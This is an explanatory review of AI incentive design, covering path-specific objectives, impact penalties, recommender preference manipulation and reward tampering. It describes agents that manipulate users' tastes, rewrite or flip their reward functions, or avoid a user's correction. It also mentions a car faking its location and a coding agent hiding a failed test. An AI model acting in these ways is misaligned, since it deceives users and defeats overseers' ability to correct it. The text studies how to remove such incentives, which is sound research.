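A designer who wants to remove such a reward must decide which parts of the environment the agent should have no incentive to control, but does not need a complete definition of manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues divide the environment into robust state, which the agent may use as a means to reward, and delicate state, which it may not. State is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily do harm by changing it.

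Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state may be subtle:

- **No ranking.** There may be no ethical ranking of the possible values, or it may be wrong to write one down. Political views are an example.
- **Vagueness.** A ranking may exist that nobody trusts the designers to describe. For instance, most people would prefer a user to be well informed, but few would trust an app's developers to define it.
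- **Unenforceability.** The designer may know exactly what to reward but be unable to make the reward stick. If the agent can alter the program that computes its reward, it can also remove the penalty for doing so.
- **Illegality.** The law may forbid the reward. A trading agent that earned reward for moving the price of an asset might be guilty of market manipulation.
- **Structure.** The designer may leave something out of the reward to keep roles separate. One agent's performance score may be an input to another agent, which needs the score to be honest. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to judges who must apply the law without regard to political consequences.

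Removing an agent's incentive to change a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that influence without an incentive is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling. Similarly, requiring users to type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. Their approach is meant for environments like these, where accidental harm is unlikely but deliberate action can do damage.

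Stability is the weakest part of the scheme. One example of harmless-looking behaviour leading to a bad outcome shows that a state is unstable, but no one knows how to prove that a state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others influence them in many directions. This is only a hypothesis, and it is less plausible when a system talks to the same person every day. *Responsible Personalisation* warns that the risks of manipulation are greatest in long-term interactions, where repeated exposure lets personalised influence accumulate.

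Farquhar and colleagues apply the distinction to a simulated recommender that affects users' preferences and loyalty. Users who click on a recommendation become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they think it is wrong to try to influence what people like but fine to earn their loyalty with good service.

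Preferences are a clear case under the test, because nobody can rank tastes in articles in a way that everyone would accept, and a recommender can narrow those tastes for its own gain. Loyalty is less subtle, since a company can reasonably reward return visits that follow from good service. In the simulation, users also become more loyal only by clicking on recommendations, but real services have other ways to bring people back. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a recommender that nudges users into a long video series and relies on their reluctance to abandon something they have already put time into. Loyalty built that way is manipulable too, and a designer who copied the simulation's division between preferences and loyalty into a real product would leave the agent free to pursue it.

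### Using something as a means and changing it at all

An impact measure, by contrast, penalises an agent for changing its environment at all. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) divides the design of such a penalty into two choices, a baseline state to compare with and a measure of deviation from it. The agent then maximises

$$\text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{deviation from the baseline}$$

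where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline is often the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. Relative reachability measures deviation by the average loss in the states that the agent can still reach, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains. Smashing a vase therefore costs more than moving a chair, which the agent can move back. Another measure, attainable utility, looks at how far an action changes the agent's ability to earn other rewards. *Low impact agency* (2023) places both in one family. Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts gains as well.

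In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea to users' preferences. They define a region of "safe shifts", such as the changes users would undergo without the system's interference, and penalise a recommender for moving preferences outside that region.

The news app shows how penalising a change differs from removing the reward for it. One day it has its usual choice between narrow content and the user's existing taste. On another day the app chooses between a feature on beekeeping and some dull filler. The feature earns 5 clicks because the user finds it relevant, and it also gives the user a lasting interest in bees, which doesn't affect the clicks. The filler earns 3.5 and changes nothing. Suppose narrow content and the beekeeping feature each shift the user's tastes by one unit:

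| Choice | Clicks | With penalty, λ = 1 | With penalty, λ = 3 | Clicks if tastes stayed as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow content | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Existing taste | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Beekeeping feature | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Filler | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A penalty stops the app from pushing narrow content only if λ is above 2, but allows the beekeeping feature only if λ is below 1.5, so no single weight does both. The path-specific score, which rates each choice as though tastes had stayed the same, does both because the app gains from the changed tastes only when it pushes narrow content. But if the feature had promoted a conspiracy theory instead of beekeeping, the numbers could be the same, and the designer would want the penalty. The path-specific score is better only if the side effects are harmless, which is the stability condition.

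Farquhar and colleagues also describe an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent could push them into the river. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one. Suppose, going beyond the original example, that the agent could also pull the person out. A penalty for the person's distance from their starting position would give the agent a reason to attempt the rescue. A path-specific objective gives no credit for moving the person, so an agent that does not use people as a means may still do nothing to help them.

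### The objection from legitimate change

People often want their preferences to change. Ashton and Franklin call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. People also have preferences about how they change, and generally welcome change that comes from learning or experience they have chosen. Ashton and Franklin argue, against Farquhar and colleagues among others, that causal analysis alone is not enough. A causal diagram can show that a recommender would gain by changing a user's taste, but not whether the user would welcome the change.

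Their remedy is to learn users' meta-preferences and to ask for consent before showing them something likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. They admit that a recommender might change the meta-preferences too, so that users would consent to whatever it did.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that the difficulty is more fundamental. In its model, a person's state of mind determines how they score the system's actions, and those actions can change their state of mind. In one example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and would score being shown one at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories gives a higher total from the third step onwards.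 The original Bob would want the system never to show them, while the converted Bob would want it always to do so, so no policy is best by both standards.

Most readers will side with the original Bob. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, the story could be about a reluctant pupil who comes to love music. The mathematics may therefore not contain enough information to distinguish good influence from bad.

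They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up improvements on that course and can still cause unwanted change |
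| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they develop as they would without the system | May leave almost nothing for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the present step only | Some influence pays off in one step, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

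ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. From the policies that pass, it picks one that no alternative improves on for every version. In Bob's case only inaction passes. They classify the method of Farquhar and colleagues as natural-shifts reward, and show that natural-shifts reward can still cause unwanted influence with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. A system that serves the preferences he would have had anyway will encourage him to write, and so make him hate writing.

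The standard of comparison is also open to dispute. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender means random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. People might also have become more polarised without the recommender.

People who evaluate language models face similar choices. The scoring guide of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) deducts 3 points if an assistant uses subtle tactics to steer a user away from a value the user has stated, and it lists unsolicited counterarguments among those tactics. Yet many people would want a friend to volunteer a counterargument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for changes in a user's moral judgments that do not reflect the user's "authentic values", so the evaluator must decide which values are authentic.

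### What defenders of the approach can answer

Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of delicate state among the limitations of their method and call it a complicated ethical decision, so they do not claim to be neutral. But it is a smaller decision than the one it replaces, because a designer who treats political views as delicate has to decide only that a recommender should not be rewarded for changing them. People who disagree about politics may well agree on that.

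Derek's case does not refute the method on its own terms either. The system encourages him to write because writing serves his ambition, and his later misery is a side effect. His preferences are unstable in the sense used by Farquhar and colleagues, who say that their method does not make an agent safe in that case. The example does show that such instability may be common.

The method removes only a recommender's reward for changing users' preferences. Ashton and Franklin write as though it would prevent the change itself, but a user who discovers beekeeping through a relevant story can still come to like it. The complaint that the method stops welcome change is stronger for the man who wants to enjoy mushrooms, because a food app with no incentive to change his tastes will help him only by accident. The designer could let him ask for that help and reward the app for giving it. The app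 would then gain by persuading people to ask, so the designer would have to treat the wish to change as delicate too.

Some influence does not need this protection. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses maths exercises, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe. A student's beliefs about fractions are not subtle, because there are right answers and a designer can reward them directly. Therapy chatbots are a harder case. They are meant to change how a person thinks, so they cannot treat a patient's state of mind as off limits, but there are no right answers to reward. Their designers have to decide which changes count as improvement and accept the risk that the system will find harmful ways to produce them.

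## Training on reward that does not pass through the delicate state

Once a designer has decided which parts of the environment are delicate, they need a score that leaves out whatever the agent gains by changing those parts. Farquhar and colleagues construct such a score, which they call a path-specific objective. It is based on an older idea from causal statistics, the effect a cause has along some routes but not others.

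### The effect along chosen routes

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a drug that treats a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. A randomised trial measures the drug's total effect, including any effect of the extra aspirin. But the manufacturer may want to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches.

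To answer this, Pearl compares a patient's condition without the drug to the same patient's condition if they took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. He calls the difference the natural direct effect. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin would answer a different question, because people also take aspirin for reasons unrelated to the drug.

Pearl's path-specific effect extends this to any set of arrows in a causal diagram. The analyst chooses a reference action, a new action and the arrows to keep, then sets the agent's action to the new one and recomputes each later variable with its usual function. The function uses the parent's recomputed value if the arrow from that parent is kept, and the value the parent would have had under the reference action if the arrow is cut. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome.

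In the news app, the reference action is to serve the user's existing taste, and we cut the arrow from the app's choice to the user's predictability. Narrow content then has a path-specific effect of 3 − 5 = −2 clicks, while its total effect is 7 − 5 = +2 clicks.

To calculate the score, the designer has to work out what would have happened in the modified model. Subtracting the unwanted route's contribution from the full return works for the news app only because its formula adds the contributions of relevance and predictability. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug's total effect is a recovery, but its natural direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing for this patient, neither route contributes anything by itself, so there is no separate contribution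 to subtract.

### Splitting the state in two

Farquhar and colleagues apply this to an agent that acts over many steps. At step *t* the environment has a robust state $S_t$ and a delicate state $Z_t$. The agent observes both and takes an action $A_t$. The current state and the action, together with chance, determine the next robust state, the next delicate state and the reward.

The reward may depend on the delicate state, as a recommender's clicks depend on its users' tastes. Removing that direct dependence from the reward function would not be enough, because tastes also influence the robust state, which includes who returns to the service, and returning users bring clicks.

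An action can affect later delicate states directly, or by changing the robust state, which changes the delicate state a step later. Farquhar and colleagues cut both routes by removing every arrow from an action or a robust state into a delicate state, from the present step onwards. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent can still respond to a user's tastes.

As in the analysis of incentives, the agent's later actions follow the policy $\pi$ that it currently expects to use. The score for a candidate action *a*, compared with a default action $\bar a$, is then

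$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{\pi,\,a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}}\right]$$

where *U* is the return and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the whole later course of the delicate state if the agent had taken the default action. In words, an action scores the return that it would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have done under the default. Strictly, the path-specific effect also subtracts the return under the default action. That number is the same for every candidate, so it does not change which action scores best.

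The candidate action has no influence on $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$, so its real effect on the delicate state does not change its score. Once the arrows are removed, the diagram has no directed path from the action to the delicate state, so the criterion of Everitt and colleagues rules out an instrumental control incentive. The lack of a path also rules out intent, because Ward and colleagues show that intent requires the same kind of path.

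Training removes these arrows only when calculating the score. The effects they represent remain in the real environment, so an agent that scores well may still change the delicate state as a side effect. This is safe only if that state is stable.

### Scoring, acting and looking again

To choose actions with this objective, the designer and the agent go through the following steps:

1. The designer chooses a default action or policy.
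2. They forecast how the delicate state would develop under that default, starting from its present value.
3. They score each candidate action by simulating the return with the forecast in place of the action's real effect on the delicate state.
4. The agent takes the best-scoring action in the real environment.
5. The agent observes the real delicate state that follows, and the forecasting starts again from there.

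In the two-day version of the news app, with existing taste as the default on both days, the forecast for tomorrow's predictability is 0. Narrow content therefore scores 8 and existing taste scores 10, so the app serves existing taste.

Suppose a friend gets the user hooked on a single subject overnight, and the app measures a predictability of 1 in the morning. Serving the user's existing taste now earns an expected 9 clicks. The app can collect the clicks that a predictable user brings, but it had no incentive the day before to make the user predictable.

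### Choosing the forecast

The default matters because the agent will optimise against it, and some defaults give more useful comparisons than others. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines, that is, three ways to forecast the delicate state:

| Baseline | Forecast | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | The delicate state develops as it would if a trusted policy were acting | A policy worth trusting, and a simulation of the whole system under it |
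| State baseline | The delicate state follows a rule based on the present state | Knowledge of how the delicate state usually changes |
| Fixed state | The delicate state stays as it is now | A measurement of its present value, and reason to expect little change |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and regard the other two as heuristics, but it is also the most demanding. For recommenders, Carroll and colleagues' 2022 work on preference shifts proposes a random recommender as the comparison. They trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences would shift. In a simulated environment, using this model worked almost as well as knowing the true preference dynamics. That is encouraging, but the simulated users followed a known mathematical model of preference change, and real users may not.

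A fixed state is the easiest to use, but the result depends largely on how often the designer measures it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, approves of at the start and then maximises that over a long series of conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Measuring his preferences again at each step lets the chatbot adapt when they change. But Carroll and colleagues warn that updating may not be enough, because a person whom the system has kept in one state of mind may ask to stay in it.

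The forecast must not depend on the action under evaluation, whichever baseline the designer uses. If the news app forecast tomorrow's predictability from the stories it was considering, it would predict 1 after narrow content and 0 otherwise. Narrow content would again score 12, and the incentive would return. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the "forecast" is what the action causes. Indirect dependence causes the same problem, because a forecast based on how many stories the user finished today would include part of the effect of choosing today's stories.

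The forecast should not depend on the agent's current policy either, or the usual proofs that training settles on a good policy no longer apply. In *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a 2016 forum post, Taylor formalises an idea of Chris Olah's in which the default is the agent's own distribution over actions. A comment on the post illustrates the difficulty with a game. The agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees this and copies it, and the agent earns 1 point if the two outputs differ. If the agent always outputs 0, the forecast is that the opponent outputs 0, so 1 looks better, and the reverse holds if it always outputs 1. The only policy consistent with its own forecast is to pick each output half the time, which gives a forecast score of 0.5, although the real reward is always 0. Taylor proves that such a consistent policy always exists, but a training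 process that keeps adjusting the policy may not find it.

Another comment describes an agent that sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. If the coin landed heads, someone will press a button afterwards. Paperclips are worth something only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it is not, so the agent should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. Under Taylor's rule, the coin does not affect the forecast, so the agent always makes whichever object is worth more. The policy and state baselines of Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem because they start from everything the agent has observed, including the coin. A fixed-state baseline would not avoid it, because the button has not been pressed when the agent chooses.

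### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues' example of the ice cream shows how the score works in a case small enough to calculate by hand. The person's position is the delicate state. The agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | 1 point, and the episode ends | 1 point, and the episode ends |
| Short path | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the episode ends |
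| Push | The person falls in, for 0 points | Nothing happens |

An agent that maximises return pushes the person in, takes the short path and earns 10 points. If the designer had thought to subtract 11 points for the push, the same behaviour would have earned −1. Farquhar and colleagues use this penalty only to judge how well the agent behaves.

The path-specific agent here uses the fixed-state baseline. While the person stands on the path, the agent scores every plan as though the person will stay there. Under that assumption, the short path earns no reward even after a push, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1 point, with or without the penalty.

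Now suppose the person falls in by accident. Once the agent observes this, the forecast is that the person stays in the river. The short path scores 10 and the long path 1, so the agent takes the short path. This is consistent with its earlier restraint, because the agent had no reason to clear the short path but never objected to using it.

The agent also has no reason not to push, because the published payoffs don't penalise delay. Pushing first and then taking the long path scores 1, the same as setting off at once. An agent that happened to break this tie by pushing would then see the person in the river and collect 10 points. A small penalty for each step would break the tie in favour of setting off at once.

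Farquhar and colleagues also consider a clumsy agent that takes a random action 10% of the time. They give its expected return as 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty, but do not say how it chooses its random actions. If it chooses uniformly from all three actions at every step, as the calculation below assumes, the figures are about 1.30 and 0.92.

At each step the agent then takes its intended action with probability 28/30 and each of the others with probability 1/30. Once the person is in the river, one of the three actions does nothing and the agent tries again, so the expected return from there is (28 × 10 + 1) / 29 ≈ 9.69. With the person still on the path, the agent intends to take the long path but pushes them in by mistake once in 30 steps, which gives (28 × 1 + 9.69) / 29 ≈ 1.30. Charging 11 points for the mistaken push gives (28 + 9.69 − 11) / 29 ≈ 0.92. The same method gives the figures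 for two other clumsy agents:

| Agent with 10% random actions | Expected return | With the penalty for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.39 | −1.23 |
| Path-specific | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Always intends the long path | 1.01 | 0.63 |

The path-specific agent does better than the rigid one on both measures because after an accident it makes use of the open path.

A badly chosen default can undo the good behaviour. Suppose, going beyond the published example, that the designer used a policy baseline whose default picks among the three actions at random. This default pushes the person in on its first move with probability 1/3. The agent could waste its first move by trying the blocked path, then take whichever path suited the forecast position of the person. That plan scores at least 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 1 = 4, while taking the long path at once scores 1. In reality the person would not move, and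 the agent would wait forever for an accident that only its default would have caused. Pushing also scores 4, since the agent gets the same forecast whatever it does, and a penalty for delay would not break this tie. The default policy must therefore not harm the delicate state itself.

### What experiments can measure

So far the forecasts have come from known rules. With real people, a designer would have to estimate the score from data, and how feasible this is depends on the number of steps.

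For a single step, Pearl shows that the average can be broken into two parts. If the noise terms in the diagram are independent, the score is

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_z \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid do(a),\, do(z)\right]\, P\left(z \mid do(\bar a)\right)$$

where *R* is the reward. One experiment applies the default action and records how often each value *z* of the delicate state follows. Another applies the candidate action, sets the delicate state to each value in turn, and records the reward. No individual has to experience both actions. An experimenter cannot set a person's tastes at will, but if the diagram leaves out no common causes, ordinary records of actions, tastes and clicks can supply the same averages.

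This breaks down over several steps. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows that, in a diagram with independent noise terms, experiments can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no "recanting witness". This is a variable that the action influences along a kept route, and that in turn influences the outcome along both a kept route and a cut one. It is called a recanting witness because the calculation needs its value under the new action for one route and its value under the reference action for the other.

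Avin and colleagues illustrate this with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients treat the headaches with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, answering this requires knowing whether the same patient would get pneumonia with AZT and whether they would get it without. Researchers can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this diagram headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

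In Farquhar and colleagues' decision process, the next robust state is a recanting witness. It influences later rewards both directly and through the delicate state, and the score should count only the direct influence.

An invented case, adapted from a pair of models in the proof by Avin and colleagues, shows what goes wrong. A news app can send an alert today, but by default it doesn't. Users who visit tomorrow develop a taste for some subject by the following day, when each user who visited and has the taste clicks once. The alert itself earns 0.1 clicks on average. In a randomised trial, a third of users visit without the alert and two thirds visit with it. Two different populations fit this result. In the first, the alert puts off everyone who would have visited without it and brings in everyone else. In the second, it puts off nobody and brings in half of those who would have stayed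 away.

The path-specific score for the alert combines each user's visit as it would be with the alert and their taste as it would be without it. Nobody in the first population has both, so the alert scores 0.1. In the second population a third of users have both, so it scores about 0.43. Sending no alert scores about 0.33 in either population. The best action therefore depends on which population the app serves, and no trial can determine which one that is, because each user can be observed only with the alert or without it.

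There are several ways around the problem, each with a drawback. In a simulator, the designer can run the same simulated user twice with the same random numbers, once for each action, and record whether the user visits each time. The score is then exact for the simulated users, but its accuracy for real users depends on the simulator. Without a simulator, the designer can assume that whether a user would visit with the alert is independent of whether they would visit without it. That gives a score of 0.1 + 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.32, slightly worse than sending no alert. But the assumption is hard to believe, since people with a habit of reading the news probably visit more in both cases. A more cautious designer could use the trial alone to bound the score between 0.1 and 0.43, but that range is too wide to tell whether sending the alert is better than not sending it.

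Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. If a visit and a taste each added half a click, independently of the other, the averages from the trial would be enough. The alert would score 0.1 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = 0.6 in both populations. The original case is difficult because a click requires both the visit and the taste, and human behaviour is full of such combinations.

Later statistical work does not remove this obstacle. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) restates questions about causal routes so that future randomised trials can test them, without comparing what one person would do under two actions at once. Its answers remain closely tied to the older approach's except where there is a recanting witness, and any delicate decision process longer than one step has one. In medicine, researchers had already used path-specific effects to choose treatments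 for individual patients, as in *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017). Farquhar and colleagues say that the medical work closest to theirs covers only one time step and makes stronger assumptions.

The forecast of the delicate state does not have to be accurate to remove the incentive to manipulate that state. As long as the forecast does not depend on the agent's action, the agent cannot raise its score by changing the delicate state. This guarantee is useful when the state is hard to measure, because it holds even if poor statistics make the forecast wrong. But a wrong forecast can still make the agent choose badly, as with the agent that waits for the person to fall into the river.

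### Lower return and hidden states

A path-specific agent usually collects less reward than an ordinary one. In the ice-cream example, it gets 1 point instead of 10. Farquhar and colleagues stress that this is not a mistake, because the reward function leaves out something the designer cares about.

With this method, developers can no longer use the return to judge whether training went well, because a low return may mean either that the agent is refraining from manipulation or that it is bad at its job. If they trained several versions and released the one that got the most clicks in a trial on real users, they would tend to pick the version that manipulated users most, and this selection would bring the incentive back. They would have to compare versions by the path-specific score instead, which depends on the same forecasts as the training. An independent check like the 11-point penalty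 is rarely available, because a designer who could write one would have little need to treat the state as delicate.

The designer must also be able to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard for a psychological state such as a belief. When the agent sees only part of the state, Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows into both the hidden and visible parts. The agent then lacks the information to calculate its own score, but a designer who knows the hidden part can calculate it during training. This is easy with simulated users, but with real users the designer would have to rely on surveys or on guesses from behaviour.

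## Freezing, simulating or decoupling the reward

A path-specific score is only as trustworthy as the reward that goes into it. An agent may be able to alter the program that computes its reward, the data that program learns from, or the opinions of the person who gives feedback. In 2020 and 2021 several teams, mostly at DeepMind, worked on training methods that remove the gain from such tampering. Farquhar and colleagues later showed that one can read these methods as path-specific objectives in which the delicate state is the reward process.

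### How an agent can tamper with its reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the reward the designer intends from the reward the agent receives. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, such as rewriting the reward function. It is narrower than reward hacking, which also includes exploiting the function as written, for example by finding a high-scoring state the designer overlooked. Feedback tampering is a form of reward tampering in which the agent influences how people train or update the function.

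In the usual causal diagram, an arrow runs from today's action to tomorrow's state, and another from that state to tomorrow's reward. To show tampering, we add a node for tomorrow's reward function, with an arrow into tomorrow's reward. If the agent can change the function's code, another arrow runs from today's action to the function. If the function is learned from a user's feedback, the path runs from the action to the user, then to the feedback, the function and the reward. In both cases, the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on the reward function, and in the second case also on the user.

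Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong, giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also walk around the user, or step on tiles that flip the sign of either reward. An agent that maximises its return sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

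### Judging the future by today's reward function

Current-reward-function optimisation, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code, makes the agent evaluate its plans with the reward function it has now. At step *k* the agent maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step *t* and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at that step.

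Suppose the grid holds two rocks and one diamond, and only the final contents of the goal area count. If the agent flips the reward for diamonds from −1 to +1 and brings in all three objects, it gets 3 under the altered reward function, but the result is worth only 2 − 1 = 1 under the current one. Bringing in only the rocks is worth 2 under the current function, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the reward.

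This creates a new problem, because tomorrow the agent will follow tomorrow's function. If the user corrects the function, the agent will start collecting diamonds, which is a loss under today's function. An agent that foresees this has an incentive to preserve its reward function. Today's action can affect tomorrow's function, which influences tomorrow's action, and that action affects the later state and its reward under today's function. In the grid world, such an agent leaves the tiles alone, but it also avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

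The solution is to make the agent plan as though it would follow its current reward function for the rest of the episode. Later reward functions then don't affect its plan, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing a change. In the grid world, this agent passes the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. However, it has no reason to seek the correction and receives it only because the user stands on its route.

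Which version is better depends on whether the designer cares more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to change it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that common algorithms may already differ here, since some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions it takes next, may preserve the reward function, while Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at every later step, may ignore changes to it.

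Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. This assumption fails if other people can inspect the function, since the agent might then change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Both also assume that the function scores states of the world and not its own later contents. The version that foresees changes must also assume that the function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

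Freezing the reward function does not protect its inputs. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. A coding agent that hides a failed test from its user does something similar. One remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera may still believe that the goal area is empty, and would then earn nothing for the picture. But this works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

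### Freezing a model of the user

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to a person by redesigning a recommender to earn reward for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to show content that the user wants.

Whether this is safe depends on how the designers obtained the model that makes the predictions, as *Discovering Agents* (2022) also points out. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests learning the model from users who have each seen only one post, or using a model that treats posts as independent of one another, so that the model excludes the influence of earlier posts.

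In the invented news app, a model fitted to users who have each seen a single item would predict 3 clicks for ten narrow items and 5 for ten items that suit existing tastes. If the designers instead fitted the model to users whom months of narrow content had already made predictable, it would predict 7 clicks for the narrow items. The app would then push narrow content, even though the model is frozen and nothing the app does can raise the model's predictions. The first model, however, can't capture anything that depends on a sequence of posts, such as boredom with a repeated subject.

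### Learning a reward function that the agent cannot steer

A frozen reward function keeps its mistakes. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that go on learning what to pursue while they are already pursuing it. Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to follow and treats the answer as final. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. Whether the child can manipulate the answer depends on what the parents would say:

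- **The parents always agree.** Asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such learning uninfluenceable, because facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent can only discover them.
- **The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. This learning is riggable.
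- **Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss.** The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the learning is unriggable. But when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent still settles the career, so the learning is not uninfluenceable.

A learning process is unriggable if, at every point, the agent's expected final reward function is the same for every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

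An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap because it would then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier to do on purpose than winning.

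Riggable learning can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either career, which makes it the worse choice for both a future banker and a future doctor. The child whose parents would disagree still asks her, because banking then earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 point from medicine.

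Armstrong and colleagues show how to use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody puts in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write the function itself. If it is instead told to maximise the function somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, it learns nothing about that function by forging a note. In general, the designer picks a harmless default policy, and the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned under that policy.

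They tested this in a grid world with the two parents, a pile of money worth 10 to a banker and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each move costs 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as the correct one. Each agent trained 1,000 times with Q-learning. Judged by the mother's answer, the best policies earned:

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
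|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The test favoured the counterfactual agent because it scored both agents by the counterfactual agent's definition of the right answer. The ordinary agent's behaviour is more informative. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids asking, because until it asks, its reward function weights the two careers equally and values the trip to the money at 4.9. In the top row, it already knows what the mother will say but has to visit her anyway, since only her actual answer changes its reward function.

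To use a counterfactual reward with real people, the agent has to estimate what they would have said under the default policy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that it can learn to do this if the mechanisms that produce people's feedback work the same way in the real and the imagined course of events. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction that nobody would have made under the default policy, such as a user's objection to something the agent has just done for the first time.

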